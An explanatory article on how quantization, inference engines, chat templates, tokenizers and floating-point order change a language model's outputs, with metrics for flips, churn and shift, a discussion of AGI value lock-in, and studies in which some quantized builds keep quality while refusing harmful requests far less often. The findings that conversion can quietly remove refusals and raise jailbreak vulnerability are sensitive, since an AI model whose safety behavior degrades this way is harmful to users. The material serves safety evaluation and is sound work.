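# How quantization, inference code and tokenizer changes alter a language model's behavior, and whether exact copies are needed to preserve its goals

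## What determines a model's behavior besides its weights

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and calculates which piece of text is likely to come next. Training sets the network's weights, which are billions of numbers that the developer saves as a file. Anyone who has the file can copy it without error. To run the model, software has to load the file, turn the user's words into numbers, combine those numbers with the weights on a chip, and turn the result back into words. Engineers often change parts of this software, usually to save money or to run the model on other machines. They also change the weights, either by rounding them to fewer digits (quantization) or by removing some (pruning).

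The original version of a model is the one its developer trains and tests, with a particular numerical precision, codebase and tokenizer. Users often run a re-implementation intended to do what the original does. Companies that serve models regularly face the question of whether the developer's test results still hold for the re-implementation. The answer also bears on the far more speculative claim that AI systems could keep the same goals for millions of years.

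### From a prompt to a reply

An inference engine is the software that loads a model and produces its replies. Two well-known engines are vLLM, common on servers, and llama.cpp, common on personal computers. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) counted 200 engines in use or available in January 2026.

The software wraps the user's message in a chat template before passing it to the model. The template consists of fixed markers that show where the message starts and ends and where the reply should begin, often with a standing instruction in front. The user never sees these markers, and they are not part of the weights, so a template can change while the weight file stays the same. Even one marker can affect accuracy. Pape and colleagues found that Ollama, a program built on llama.cpp, added a start-of-text marker to the front of prompts they had already formatted.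 Removing it raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with 8 billion weights, by 8.34 percentage points on GSM8K, a set of school math problems.

A tokenizer then splits the wrapped text into pieces called tokens and replaces each with its number in a fixed list. The lock question might become seven numbers, one for each word and one for the question mark. A revised tokenizer could split the same sentence in different places or number the pieces differently, so the model would receive different input from identical text. Some engines use their own tokenizer. *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect* (2026) reports that Ollama does this and also downloads a converted weight file from its own registry. A comparison between Ollama and another engine therefore mixes the effects of the code with those of the file.

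The engine then uses each token number to select a row of weights, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers, and passes the lists for all the tokens through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies them by large tables of weights and mixes in information from earlier tokens. Nearly all of this work is multiplication and addition, and a single output number can be the sum of thousands of products. Low-level routines called kernels compute these sums. Without changing the weight file, an operator can change the kernels, the chips or the precision of the arithmetic, spread the work over more chips, or process more users' requests together in a batch. The operator can also choose whether the engine caches intermediate results for earlier tokens or recalculates them.

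The last layer produces a score for every token in the vocabulary, usually tens of thousands or more. A decoding rule uses these scores to choose the next token. If "You" scores 18.3 and "Sorry" scores 18.2, greedy decoding picks "You" because it has the highest score, and the reply will probably go on to explain lock-picking. Other rules choose tokens at random, favoring those with higher scores, or first lower the scores of tokens that have already appeared. Ollama applies such a repetition penalty by default. When Pape and colleagues switched it off, the GSM8K accuracy of DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B, a small model that writes out its reasoning, rose by 11.67 points. Engines also break exact ties differently. The widely used PyTorch library picks the token with the lower ID number, while the choice in LMDeploy depends on the timing of parallel computations.

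The engine adds the chosen token to the input and repeats the calculation for the next one, until the model produces an end marker or the reply reaches a length limit. That limit is another setting outside the weights, and it can change a model's score greatly. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) ran Qwen3-8B on GSM8K with the same prompts, greedy decoding and scoring rule throughout. The model got 0.08% of the problems right with a limit of eight tokens, which cut off every reply, and 93.18% with a limit of 1,024.

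Finally, the engine converts the token numbers back into text. In a test, another program then extracts the answer from that text. Verma scored the same set of Qwen3-8B replies with three rules for locating the final number and got accuracies from 54.59% to 90.37%. A reported difference between an original and a re-implementation is therefore evidence about behavior only if the tester used the same length limit and scoring rule for both.

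### Number formats

Computers store most weights as floating-point numbers, the binary form of scientific notation. One bit gives the sign, some bits give the exponent (how large or small the number is), and the rest, the mantissa, give its significant digits. The 32-bit format FP32 holds about seven decimal digits. Of the two common 16-bit formats, FP16 uses more bits for the mantissa and holds about three digits, but it cannot represent numbers above 65,504. BF16 covers the same range as FP32 but holds only two to three digits.

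A number stored in 8 bits or fewer has too little range to be useful on its own, so the usual formats let a block of neighboring weights share a scale factor. NVIDIA's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) describes one such format, NVFP4, for the company's recent chips. Each 4-bit element can only be 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, with either sign. Every 16 elements share an 8-bit scale, normally chosen so that the largest absolute value in the block is stored as 6.

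For example, if the largest weight in a block is 0.30, the scale is 0.05. A weight of 0.12 becomes 2.4 in units of the scale, rounds to 2, and converts back to 0.10. Its rounding error, the quantized weight minus the original, is −0.02. A weight of 0.01 becomes 0.2 and rounds to zero. Blocks are kept small because one large weight makes the rounding coarser for every other weight in its block.

| Format | Sign, exponent, mantissa bits | Bits per weight, including scale | Size of 7 billion weights |
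|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 1, 8, 23 | 32 | 28 GB |
| BF16 | 1, 8, 7 | 16 | 14 GB |
| FP16 | 1, 5, 10 | 16 | 14 GB |
| MXFP8 | 1, 4, 3 or 1, 5, 2 | 8.25 | 7.2 GB |
| NVFP4 | 1, 2, 1 | 4.5 | 3.9 GB |

The last column shows why quantization is popular. To produce each token, a computer must move billions of weights from memory to the processor, and on personal machines this often takes longer than the arithmetic. *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (2026) describes how llama.cpp used 4-bit weights to fit a 7-billion-parameter model into the ordinary memory of a home computer.

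Quantization in this sense produces a new weight file. The precision of the arithmetic is a separate choice that can change a reply on its own. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and Zhou (2026) ran the same model on the same prompts, with greedy decoding and identical hardware, and got different outputs in BF16 and FP16, although both formats use 16 bits.

The highest-precision version of a model is not always the original. In November 2026, Thinking Machines Lab's *End-to-End 4-Bit Training* described Inkling 2 Small, a model whose expert layers (blocks of weights, only some of which are used for each token) ran in the 4-bit format NVFP4 throughout training. Running those layers at 16 bits would therefore depart from the original model.

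### Why the order of addition matters

In ordinary arithmetic the order of a sum makes no difference. In floating-point arithmetic it does, because the computer rounds after every step. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives a tiny example:

(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

Writing 10²⁰ + 0.1 exactly takes 22 digits, but the format used here keeps about 16, so the 0.1 in the first line is lost before the subtraction. In another example from the same article, a computer adds eight numbers in 10,000 random orders. Their true sum is zero, but the computer returns 102 different totals, nearly all very slightly off.

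Inside a language model, the order in which numbers are added depends on how a kernel divides its work. One processor core can add 4,096 products in sequence, or two cores can each add half and then combine their subtotals. The two methods round at different points, so their totals can differ slightly. In fast kernels, the order depends on the size and shape of the job, so a request batched with others may be computed differently from one processed alone. This is the main reason an unchanged server can answer the same prompt differently at different times, even under greedy decoding, because the batch size varies with the server's load. The arithmetic itself involves little randomness. Thinking Machines Lab repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same data and got the same bits every time.

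Caching or switching chips also changes the order. Yuan, Li, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, tested greedy decoding in 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. Scores varied between combinations in the 16-bit formats, but the variation was close to zero in FP32. FP32 doubles the memory that the weights occupy, and it makes the discrepancies very small without removing them. A discrepancy in the last digits changes the reply only where two tokens have almost equal scores, as "You" and "Sorry" had above.

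### What error correction protects

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) makes the speculative claim about goals. It assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. The paper argues that people could use AGI to build institutions that pursue a chosen set of values for millions, and plausibly trillions, of years. It leaves open how likely anyone is to do this.

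Finnveden and colleagues argue that human institutions drift partly because each generation passes on its values imperfectly and written constitutions record too little to settle new cases. An AI system that understood the founders' values in detail could serve as the record, and as software it could last unchanged. The simplest way to protect it from errors is to keep several copies and use the majority value of each bit. If each copy of a bit has an independent one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, a majority of three copies is wrong about three times in a trillion, and a majority of five about once in 10¹⁷. Error-correcting codes reach the same reliability with much less extra storage. Earthquakes and fires damage many bits at once, so Finnveden and colleagues propose keeping copies in many distant places. Only a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate action could then destroy them all.

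People also routinely use checksums, which are short numbers computed from every bit of a file. The owner recomputes the checksum after copying the file or storing it for a long time. With a good checksum, changing even one bit almost certainly changes the number. If the new number doesn't match the old one, the owner can replace the damaged file with a sound copy. These methods work very well for weight files, and Finnveden and colleagues have good reason to call this part of their case solid.

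A model's behavior depends on more than its weights: reply = F(*w*, *s*, *x*), where *w* is the weights, *x* is the prompt and *s* is the template, tokenizer, engine, kernels, chip and decoding rule. A matching checksum shows that every bit of *w* is the same as in the original, but it doesn't verify *s*. An owner can store and check the software in the same way, but no chip will last for millions of years, and whoever builds its replacement will have to write kernels for the new chip.

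Finnveden and colleagues extend error correction from storage to computation. Their scheme breaks a calculation into parts, runs each part on several pieces of hardware and passes on the most common result. A computation of *n* operations then needs only on the order of *n* log *n*. But the vote works only if machines without faults produce exactly the same result, and those with different kernels can produce results that differ in the last digits. The vote also guards only against faults in carrying out a given program. If every machine runs a new engine that inserts a stray start marker, they will all produce the same result, but it will differ from what the original engine would have produced.

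This gap in error correction does not necessarily defeat the larger argument. Digital arithmetic is discrete, so a new machine can in principle reproduce the old one's rounding bit for bit, though more slowly. Finnveden and colleagues also accept that a system's values can change even if its data is stored without loss. They are concerned about drift when a system learns new facts, and one of their remedies is to reset it often to a well-tested state. Re-implementation complicates that remedy, because the tests covered the file as run by particular software on particular hardware.

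### Two questions about identity

The cases above show that bit-identical weights do not guarantee identical behavior in the strictest sense. The open questions are how large the differences are, which changes cause them, and whether they affect the behavior people care about.

A model may not need bit-identical weights to keep the same goals. *AGI and Lock-in* uses "goals" to mean what a system's actions systematically achieve, so a system that words an answer differently may still pursue the same ends. If a re-implementation can match the original closely enough in what its actions achieve, an institution could replace its hardware and rewrite its code without losing what it meant to preserve.

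Nobody can measure a model's goals directly, so the evidence comes from narrower behavior. To assess safety, researchers most often measure how often a model refuses requests that its developer trained it to decline, such as requests for help with a weapon. Refusals are easy to count. A tester sends a fixed list of harmful prompts to both versions of the model, and a person or another model judges whether each reply refuses or complies. A second list of harmless prompts shows whether a version has simply started refusing everything. Testers also add jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around the model's training. Pape and colleagues found that the vulnerability of DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B to JailbreakBench, a public set of jailbreaks, varied by 8.9 percentage points with the choice of inference engine alone.

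## How a small numerical error becomes a different answer

Rounding a model's weights, or adding numbers in a different order, changes almost every score that the last layer produces. Under greedy decoding, most of these changes don't affect the text, because the output changes only when a different token gets the highest score.

### The margin

The margin is the gap between the two highest scores. In the lock-picking example, "You" led "Sorry" by a margin of 0.1. If a re-implementation raises both scores by 0.5, the margin and the reply stay the same. If it lowers "You" by 0.04 and raises "Sorry" by 0.03, the margin shrinks to 0.03, but "You" still has the higher score. If it lowers "You" by the same 0.04 but raises "Sorry" by 0.08, "Sorry" leads by 0.02 and the reply begins as a refusal.

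According to Du and colleagues, a flip, or change in the top token, occurs if and only if some other token's score rises relative to the leader's by more than the original gap between them. The new top token is usually the original runner-up, but a lower-ranked token can also overtake both.

They measured both the numerical error and the gap between the top two tokens' scores in TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights, by running it in BF16 and FP16. A typical score differed by about 0.026 between the two formats, so the gap between two scores changed by roughly 0.04. Out of 100 math prompts, 59 produced different replies. In 30 of those, the top two tokens were exactly tied where the replies diverged. Where replies stayed the same, the median gap at comparable points was 5.9, far larger than the error. The error that built up inside the layers was about equally large in both groups,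 so its size did not explain which replies changed.

Quantization to 4 bits causes much larger errors than a switch between 16-bit formats, and it puts wider margins at risk. Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026), in *The Vulnerability Window*, treat the error in a margin as random, with a bell-shaped distribution centered on zero. The chance of a flip is then

P(flip) = Φ(−|*m*| / σ)

where *m* is the original margin, σ is the typical size of the error in it, and Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a given point. A margin equal to σ flips about 16% of the time, one twice as large about 2%, and one three times as large about 0.1%.

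Shewale and colleagues tested this on reward models, which score candidate replies so that a developer can pick the better one. Across 30 combinations of model and quantization method, at least 89% of flips occurred where the margin was smaller than 2σ. The formula predicted somewhat too many flips in all 30. It was less accurate for chat models acting as judges. In one case it predicted a flip rate of 23.6% but the observed rate was 37.6%, so real errors are not always bell-shaped. The tests also showed that large models withstand rounding better because fewer of their decisions have small margins. Between the 0.6-billion-parameter and 8-billion-parameter versions of one reward model, the share of decisions with margins under 2σ fell from 24.9% to 7.0%, and the flip rate under one 4-bit method fell from 6.83% to 1.21%.

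### Measuring the difference between two versions

A model turns its scores into probabilities by raising *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. A margin of 0.1 makes "You" about 1.1 times as probable as "Sorry". Comparing the two versions' probabilities gives more detail than comparing their top tokens.

For a fair comparison, both versions must be given the same text. In teacher forcing, the original model generates a reply, and then both versions predict each token of that reply from the original's preceding tokens, even where they would have chosen different ones. Otherwise, after a single early flip, the two versions would be continuing different texts, and later differences would mix the numerical error with the effect of the new text.

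Let *p*ₜ(*v*) be the probability that the original gives to token *v* at position *t*, *q*ₜ(*v*) the probability from the re-implementation, and *T* the number of positions. Three measures are in common use:

Flip rate = (1/*T*) × (number of positions where *p*ₜ and *q*ₜ have different top tokens)

Total variation = (1/*T*) Σₜ ½ Σᵥ |*p*ₜ(*v*) − *q*ₜ(*v*)|

KL divergence = (1/*T*) Σₜ Σᵥ *p*ₜ(*v*) ln[*p*ₜ(*v*) / *q*ₜ(*v*)]

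The flip rate is the share of positions where greedy decoding would choose a different token. Total variation is the average amount of probability that has to move between tokens to turn one version's predictions into the other's. The ½ is needed because the sum counts all moved probability twice, once as a loss and once as a gain. In *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models*, Helcig, Kurtić and Alistarh (2026) give an equivalent interpretation for random sampling, in which one minus the total variation is the highest achievable chance that the two versions draw the same token.

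Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, weighting each token by its probability under the original. It is zero when the predictions are identical and has no upper limit. It rises steeply if the re-implementation gives almost no probability to a token that is likely under the original. Its unit is the nat because the logarithm is natural.

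Two invented positions with three possible tokens show how the measures can disagree:

| Position | Original | Re-implementation | Total variation | KL | Flip? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close call | 50%, 45%, 5% | 46%, 49%, 5% | 0.04 | 0.003 | Yes |
| Clear favorite | 90%, 5%, 5% | 86%, 9%, 5% | 0.04 | 0.012 | No |

The same amount of probability moves in both rows, but the token changes only in the close call, which has the lower KL. So neither total variation nor KL determines whether the token changes at a single position. Averages over thousands of positions are much more regular.

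### Total variation, KL and the flip rate

*How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) compared the three measures on 802 altered copies of 19 open models, which had between 1 billion and 72 billion weights. The copies were altered in nine ways: three methods of quantizing weights, three of pruning individual weights, quantizing the cache of intermediate results, removing whole layers, and adding random noise. The comparison used five collections of text, including school math, multiple-choice questions and encyclopedia articles.

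The flip rate was close to the total variation almost everywhere. The median ratio of the two was 1.05, and 95% of the copies had ratios between 0.89 and 1.29. A total variation of 0.03 therefore means that roughly 3% of tokens change, whatever the method of alteration. KL also rose with the flip rate, but flips grew only as its square root. The reason takes a few steps:

1. Suppose an alteration changes every score by an amount proportional to a small number ε, so that doubling ε doubles each error.
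2. The margin is the difference between two scores, so it also moves in proportion to ε.
3. A flip requires a margin smaller than the move, and a move in the right direction. Let ρ be the share of positions per unit of margin, for margins close to zero. The flip rate is then about ρ × (average size of the move) / 2. The division by two reflects that errors widen margins about as often as they narrow them. If ρ is 0.1 and the average move is 0.04, about 0.2% of tokens flip. The flip rate is thus proportional to ε.
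4. KL is zero when ε is zero and positive on both sides of it. A smooth curve is flat at its lowest point, so KL has no term proportional to ε, and its first term is proportional to ε².
5. If KL grows as ε², then ε grows as the square root of KL, and so does the flip rate.

The result is

flip rate ≈ κ × √KL

where κ is a conversion factor that depends on the model and the text. Halving the number of flips means cutting KL to a quarter. Felicio saw this in Gemma 3 models that Google had trained to tolerate 4-bit rounding. Compared with ordinary 4-bit copies, their KL was 0.29 to 0.57 times as large, but their flip rate was still 0.55 to 0.77 times as large. Fitted to the data, the power was not exactly one half. Its average ran from 0.48 on encyclopedia text to 0.53 on school math.

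The conversion factor ranged from 0.130 to 0.565. A reported KL of 0.01 has a square root of 0.1, so the formula implies that 1.3% to 5.7% of tokens change. Simple rounding to 4 bits gave a median KL of 0.108, which implies that about 4% to 19% of tokens change.

Most of this spread comes from the way KL is averaged. Suppose one copy has a KL of 0.01 at every position, and another has a KL of 0.04 at one position in four and zero elsewhere, so both average 0.01. The number of flips should follow the average square root of KL, which is 0.1 for the first copy and 0.05 for the second. The second copy should therefore have about half as many flips. Math solutions resemble the second case, because most of their tokens are nearly certain and a few account for nearly all of the divergence.

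Total variation avoids this problem because it grows in proportion to ε at each position. In the simplest case, where only two tokens are plausible and small margins of every size are equally common, its average is ρ × (average size of the move) / 2, the same as the flip rate. In real text, wide margins are rarer than narrow ones, which raises the ratio of flips to total variation, but tokens outside the top two also gain and lose probability, which lowers it. Felicio found that these two effects largely cancel.

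This affects comparisons between published figures. Felicio compared pairs of copies, drawn from different models and texts, whose flip rates differed by at least 10%. KL ranked 11% of these pairs in the wrong order, giving the lower value to the copy that had changed more tokens, while total variation misranked 1%. When both copies came from the same model and were tested on the same text, KL misranked only 0.2% of pairs.

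### Where these relations break down

The square-root rule holds up to a KL of about 0.25 but increasingly underestimates flips above that. It fails completely at 2 bits per weight, where KL reached 8 to 18 nats and 94% to 100% of tokens flipped, so the flip rate could hardly rise further. Total variation also has a maximum, of one, and its ratio to the flip rate stayed within about 25% of the usual value.

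In the hardest test, Felicio wrote down predictions for eight models before measuring them on Python programs. The ratio of flips to total variation was between 0.98 and 1.05 for all eight. The predictions about KL did much worse. The nine-method study had found that all kinds of alteration followed nearly the same KL curve, but on code this failed for every model. In a later test on three new models, the ratio on code fell to 0.91 for one, Mistral-Nemo. Total variation is thus a good guide to the number of flips, but no theorem guarantees that the ratio equals one. A ratio near one depends on the errors changing the scores roughly as random noise would.

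Khan and Tiwari (2026), in *Sirius-Tiamat*, found a larger departure in Laya, a small model that chooses between named options instead of writing text. For rounded weights, the median ratio was 0.92 on tasks like those in its training. Total variation did not track flips when they deleted layers, and the median ratio across all methods was 1.75 on unfamiliar questions. Flips also became much more common on unfamiliar material. One 4-bit version changed 4.3% of decisions on the familiar tasks and 21.4% on public test questions, so a flip rate measured on one kind of text is weak evidence about the rate on another.

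### From one token to a whole reply

A low flip rate per token can still change most long replies. If each token has a chance *f* of flipping, and the flips are independent, then a reply of *n* tokens stays identical with probability

(1 − *f*)ⁿ

If each token has a 1% chance of differing, a 200-token reply stays identical 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 13% of the time. A KL of 0.01 implies a per-token chance *f* between 1.3% and 5.7%. The reply stays identical about 7% of the time at the low end of that range and less than one time in 100,000 at the high end.

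The formula's assumption that flips are independent is a strong one. Narrow margins tend to cluster, since some replies involve many close choices and others almost none, and Felicio found that disagreements between versions cluster too. Suppose half of all replies have no chance of a flip and the other half have a 2% chance per token. The average is still 1%, but about 51% of 200-token replies now stay identical. The formula is useful for showing that longer replies are more likely to diverge, but a tester who wants the true share of identical replies has to generate the replies and compare them.

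After the first flip, the two versions continue from different text, so their replies can become very different even if no further numerical error occurs. In Du and colleagues' comparison of BF16 with FP16, the first difference typically came 34 to 50 tokens into the reply. Of the 59 TinyLlama replies that diverged, 24 differed in length.

Replies can differ in wording and still give the same answer. "The total is 12" and "So the total is 12" differ from the first token onward. TinyLlama's replies in the two formats were identical for 41% of math problems, but the final number matched for 58%. Those matches are little evidence of quality, because TinyLlama gets nearly all of these problems wrong. Qwen2.5-3B is a stronger example. It wrote the same program in both formats for only 26.2% of coding problems, but the two programs either both passed or both failed for 97.6%.

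Helcig and colleagues compared Qwen3-8B with a careful quantization of it at 5.7 bits per weight. Under teacher forcing, where the quantized model returns to the original's text after each mismatch, 124 of 6,531 tokens differed (1.9%), with at least one difference in each of the 15 replies. They judged all the differences to be stylistic, such as synonyms and punctuation. However, the test doesn't show what would have happened if the quantized model had continued from its own choices. Although a flip between "The" and "A" is usually harmless, one between "You" and "Sorry" at the start of a reply can decide whether the model helps.

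### Answers that change in both directions

Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) found in *Accuracy is Not All You Need* that compression can change many of a model's answers while barely changing its total score. They compared 16-bit models with six kinds of quantized copy on seven standard tests. Accuracy usually changed by no more than 2 percentage points, but as many as 13.6% of answers went from right to wrong or from wrong to right. They called these changes "flips" and did not count changes from one wrong answer to another, which would have raised the figure further.

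Rounding spoils some correct answers, but it repairs almost as many wrong ones, even though a wrong answer to a four-option question can also change to another wrong answer. This is because a model tends to be less sure when it is wrong, so rounding changes its wrong answers more often. For the 70-billion-weight Llama 2 chat model on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the average gap in probability between the top two options was 0.758 when the model was right and 0.434 when it was wrong. A 4-bit copy changed 5.0% of the correct answers and 13.2% of the incorrect ones.

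If a model gets 600 of 1,000 questions right, then at those rates its copy gets 30 of those 600 wrong and changes 53 of the 400 wrong answers. If 40% of those 53 new answers are correct, the copy gains 21 correct answers. Its accuracy falls by only 0.9 points, although 51 answers have changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

Answers also change without quantization. When Du and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-3B on 100 math problems in two 16-bit formats, BF16 and FP16, it solved 9 problems only in BF16 and 10 only in FP16. Its overall scores were 27% in BF16 and 28% in FP16. Llama-3.2-3B, which is more accurate and ran with its own chat template, had such changes on only 2% of problems.

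Dutta and colleagues argued that flips matter because compressed copies also wrote worse free-form replies. GPT-4 gave the original 70-billion-weight model 7.43 out of 10 and its six quantized copies between 6.80 and 7.23. But one 4-bit copy of the 13-billion-weight model scored 0.29 points higher than its original, a gain they attributed to noise in the grading. Noise of that size could also explain part of the drop in the larger model's scores.

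Later work has extended the finding to other tasks and separated the number of changes from their direction. Rababah, Qamar and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalency*, found changed behavior in copies from 8 bits down to 2, even where accuracy held steady. Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Is Not Direction*, tested 69 quantized copies of two models on tasks such as coding, math and following instructions. They write the score of a copy as

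new score = old score + *V* × (2*g* − 1) / *N*

where *V* is the number of questions that change between right and wrong, *g* is the fraction of those changes that are improvements, and *N* is the number of questions. With *g* at one half the score stays put, however large *V* is. Among the 17 copies closest to one of the originals, KL had a correlation of 0.94 with the number of changes and none with the overall score. KL can therefore show that a copy has moved without showing whether it has become better or worse.

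Felicio reports an extreme case in which two pruned copies of Gemma-3-4B had the same KL divergence on math problems and nearly the same flip rate, but one lost 33.3 points of accuracy and the other gained 4.8.

### Churn and shift

The same distinction applies to refusals, where the outcome is "refuses" or "complies" instead of "right" or "wrong". Churn is the share of prompts on which the judged outcome differs between two versions, in either direction. Shift is the net change in the rate. If *a* prompts go from refusal to compliance and *b* go the other way, out of *N*, then

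churn = (*a* + *b*) / *N*

shift in the refusal rate = (*b* − *a*) / *N*

The following invented figures are for 1,000 harmful prompts, of which the original refuses 900:

| Build | Refusal to compliance | Compliance to refusal | Churn | Refusal rate | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 40 | 8% | 90% | 0 points |
| B | 45 | 35 | 8% | 89% | −1 point |
| C | 80 | 0 | 8% | 82% | −8 points |

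All three builds (converted copies of the model) have the same churn, but only C clearly refuses less. Build A treats 80 prompts differently and still refuses as often as the original, as one would expect if small errors had changed close decisions at random. Those changes may matter a great deal to the 40 users who now get a harmful answer, and to anyone who relied on the original's reply to a particular prompt. But a tendency is how often a model does something across many cases, and A's figures don't suggest a greater willingness to help with harmful requests.

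Build B's difference of 10 could easily be luck, because if each of its 80 changes is equally likely to go either way, the two counts will typically differ by about √80, or 9. By the same reasoning, C's result would be practically impossible by chance. Shewale and colleagues found a real case like build A, a 4-bit reward model that changed 119 of 2,985 decisions, 60 for the worse and 59 for the better. Its accuracy fell by 0.03 percentage points.

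Random sampling alone can also change individual verdicts, even when the model stays the same. In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026), two sampled runs of the same Qwen2.5-3B weights got different verdicts on 15.1% of prompts. An 8-bit build under greedy decoding changed 3% to 10% of verdicts but did not shift the overall rate.

A shift in a model's behavior does not by itself show what caused it. Suppose a model refuses 900 requests and complies with 100, and numerical errors flip 5% of each. The errors turn 45 refusals into compliances and 5 compliances into refusals. The refusal rate falls by 4 percentage points because there were more refusals to flip, not because the errors favor compliance. Shewale and colleagues saw this effect when they gave quantized reward models a correct math solution alongside persuasive wrong ones. In the smaller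 models, one 4-bit method made 146 choices worse and 54 better, even though a wrong choice was more likely to flip than a right one.

Two real changes can also cancel out, leaving a shift of zero. If all 40 of build A's new compliances concerned weapons and all 40 of its new refusals concerned medicines, its tendencies on both subjects would have changed, but only separate counts for each would show it.

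## What quantization does to refusal and other safety behavior

A quantized model can answer many individual prompts differently and still refuse as often as the original. Researchers testing quantized models have found effects ranging from almost no change in refusals to the loss of most of them. The results may differ partly because conversion tools round weights in different ways.

### How the main formats round weights

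The simplest method, rounding to nearest, moves each weight to the closest value the format can store. A 4-bit code can represent sixteen values. In many formats these are evenly spaced, and a group of neighboring weights shares a step (the distance between adjacent values) and an offset (where the values start). Suppose a group contains the weights 0.12, −0.31, 0.68 and 0.04, and its values run from −0.6 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1. The weights become 0.1, −0.3, 0.7 and 0.0. Their sum moves from 0.53 to 0.50, because the four rounding errors (−0.02, 0.01, 0.02 and −0.04) partly cancel.

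Groups are larger in practice. mlx-lm, a tool for running models on Apple computers, uses groups of 64 weights by default. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* reports that this takes 4.5 bits per weight. The extra half bit comes from storing a 16-bit step and a 16-bit offset for each group. Groups of 32 take 5 bits per weight but usually reduce the error.

A layer multiplies each weight by an input before adding the results, so the effect of a rounding error depends on the size of that input. If all four inputs in the example are 1, the output changes by only 0.03. If the fourth input is 10 and the others are 1, the output should be 0.89, but the rounded weights give 0.50 because the small fourth weight was rounded to zero.

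Two widely used methods, AWQ and GPTQ, are designed to preserve the layer's output rather than each weight. AWQ uses sample text to find the inputs that matter most, then scales up their weights before rounding and scales down the inputs to match (tianpan.co, 2026). With a factor of 4, the fourth weight becomes 0.16, which rounds to 0.2, and its input becomes 2.5. The output is now 1.00, and the error falls from 0.39 to 0.11.

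GPTQ rounds the weights in sequence and adjusts the remaining ones to compensate for the error so far. If it starts with the fourth weight, rounding it to zero lowers the output by 0.4. Raising the other three weights by about 0.13 each offsets this, and they then round to 0.3, −0.2 and 0.8. The output is 0.90, very close to the original, although all three weights are further from their starting values than plain rounding would leave them. GPTQ also relies on sample text, because an adjustment that suits one set of inputs can be wrong for another. That text is usually ordinary writing, so neither method specifically preserves the model's response to a harmful request.

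GGUF, the file format that llama.cpp reads, can hold weights at many precisions. In a name such as Q4_K_M, the 4 means roughly 4 bits per weight, and the K marks a family of formats that also round the step sizes to save space. The M marks a medium-sized mixture, in which some weight tables get more bits than the rest. A Q4_K_M file of a 3-billion-weight model averages about 5 bits per weight.

The safety tests also cover several other formats. NF4 rounds each weight to one of sixteen values, which are closer together near zero, where most weights lie. LLM.int8() rounds both weights and inputs to 8 bits but keeps unusually large inputs at 16 bits. QUIK leaves the most important weights unrounded. AQLM and QuIP# replace each group of weights with an entry from a table of common patterns, which works better at very low precision than rounding each weight separately.

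All of these methods can convert a model after its main training is over. In quantization-aware training, the developer simulates the rounding while training continues so that the weights can adapt to it, as with the Gemma 3 models that Felicio tested. Inkling 2 Small's expert layers were in 4 bits throughout training, so its developer's refusal tests already measure 4-bit behavior. Converting the model to another 4-bit format still introduces new errors.

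Different quantization methods tend to produce large errors on the same texts. In *Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLM Quantization?*, Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared 50 pairs of 3-bit and 4-bit methods on models with 7 to 70 billion weights. On a collection of web pages, the average correlation between two methods' errors was 0.82. This correlation is between the sizes of the errors, so it doesn't show whether two builds with equally large errors would both refuse a given request.

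### Quality can hold while refusal falls

Before releasing a quantized model, developers usually check that it still writes and reasons about as well as the original. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested whether a model that passes this check can skip safety tests. The study used six open-weight models from four families, with roughly 1 to 7 billion weights each. Every model had GGUF builds at several precisions and a GPTQ build, and all but one had an AWQ build. The baseline for each model was the 16-bit version where available, and otherwise the most precise build. Including the six baselines, the study covered 51 combinations of model and format.

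Kadadekar measured each build's quality with up to 735 prompts, covering summarization, question answering, coding and creative writing. One quality score, BERTScore, uses another language model to rate how close a reply is in meaning to a reference answer. Another 468 prompts tested safety. They included plainly harmful requests (from AdvBench, a public list), jailbreaks, questions that invite common false beliefs (TruthfulQA) and questions that invite stereotypes (BBQ).

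A build counted as a "hidden danger" if its quality stayed within 2 points of the baseline while its refusal rate fell by at least 10 points. Nine builds qualified, and a tenth did not because its quality fell slightly too far.

| Model | Format | Change in BERTScore (points) | Change in refusal rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ | +8.49 | −68.18 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | AWQ | +8.27 | −61.82 |
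| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.21 | −55.45 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ | −0.83 | −22.73 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | GPTQ | 0.00 | −20.91 |
| Mistral 7B | AWQ | −1.46 | −15.91 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Q3_K_S | +0.98 | −13.64 |
| Mistral 7B | GPTQ | −0.26 | −12.27 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Q2_K | +2.39 | −12.27 |
| Mistral 7B (near miss) | Q2_K | −2.12 | −11.36 |

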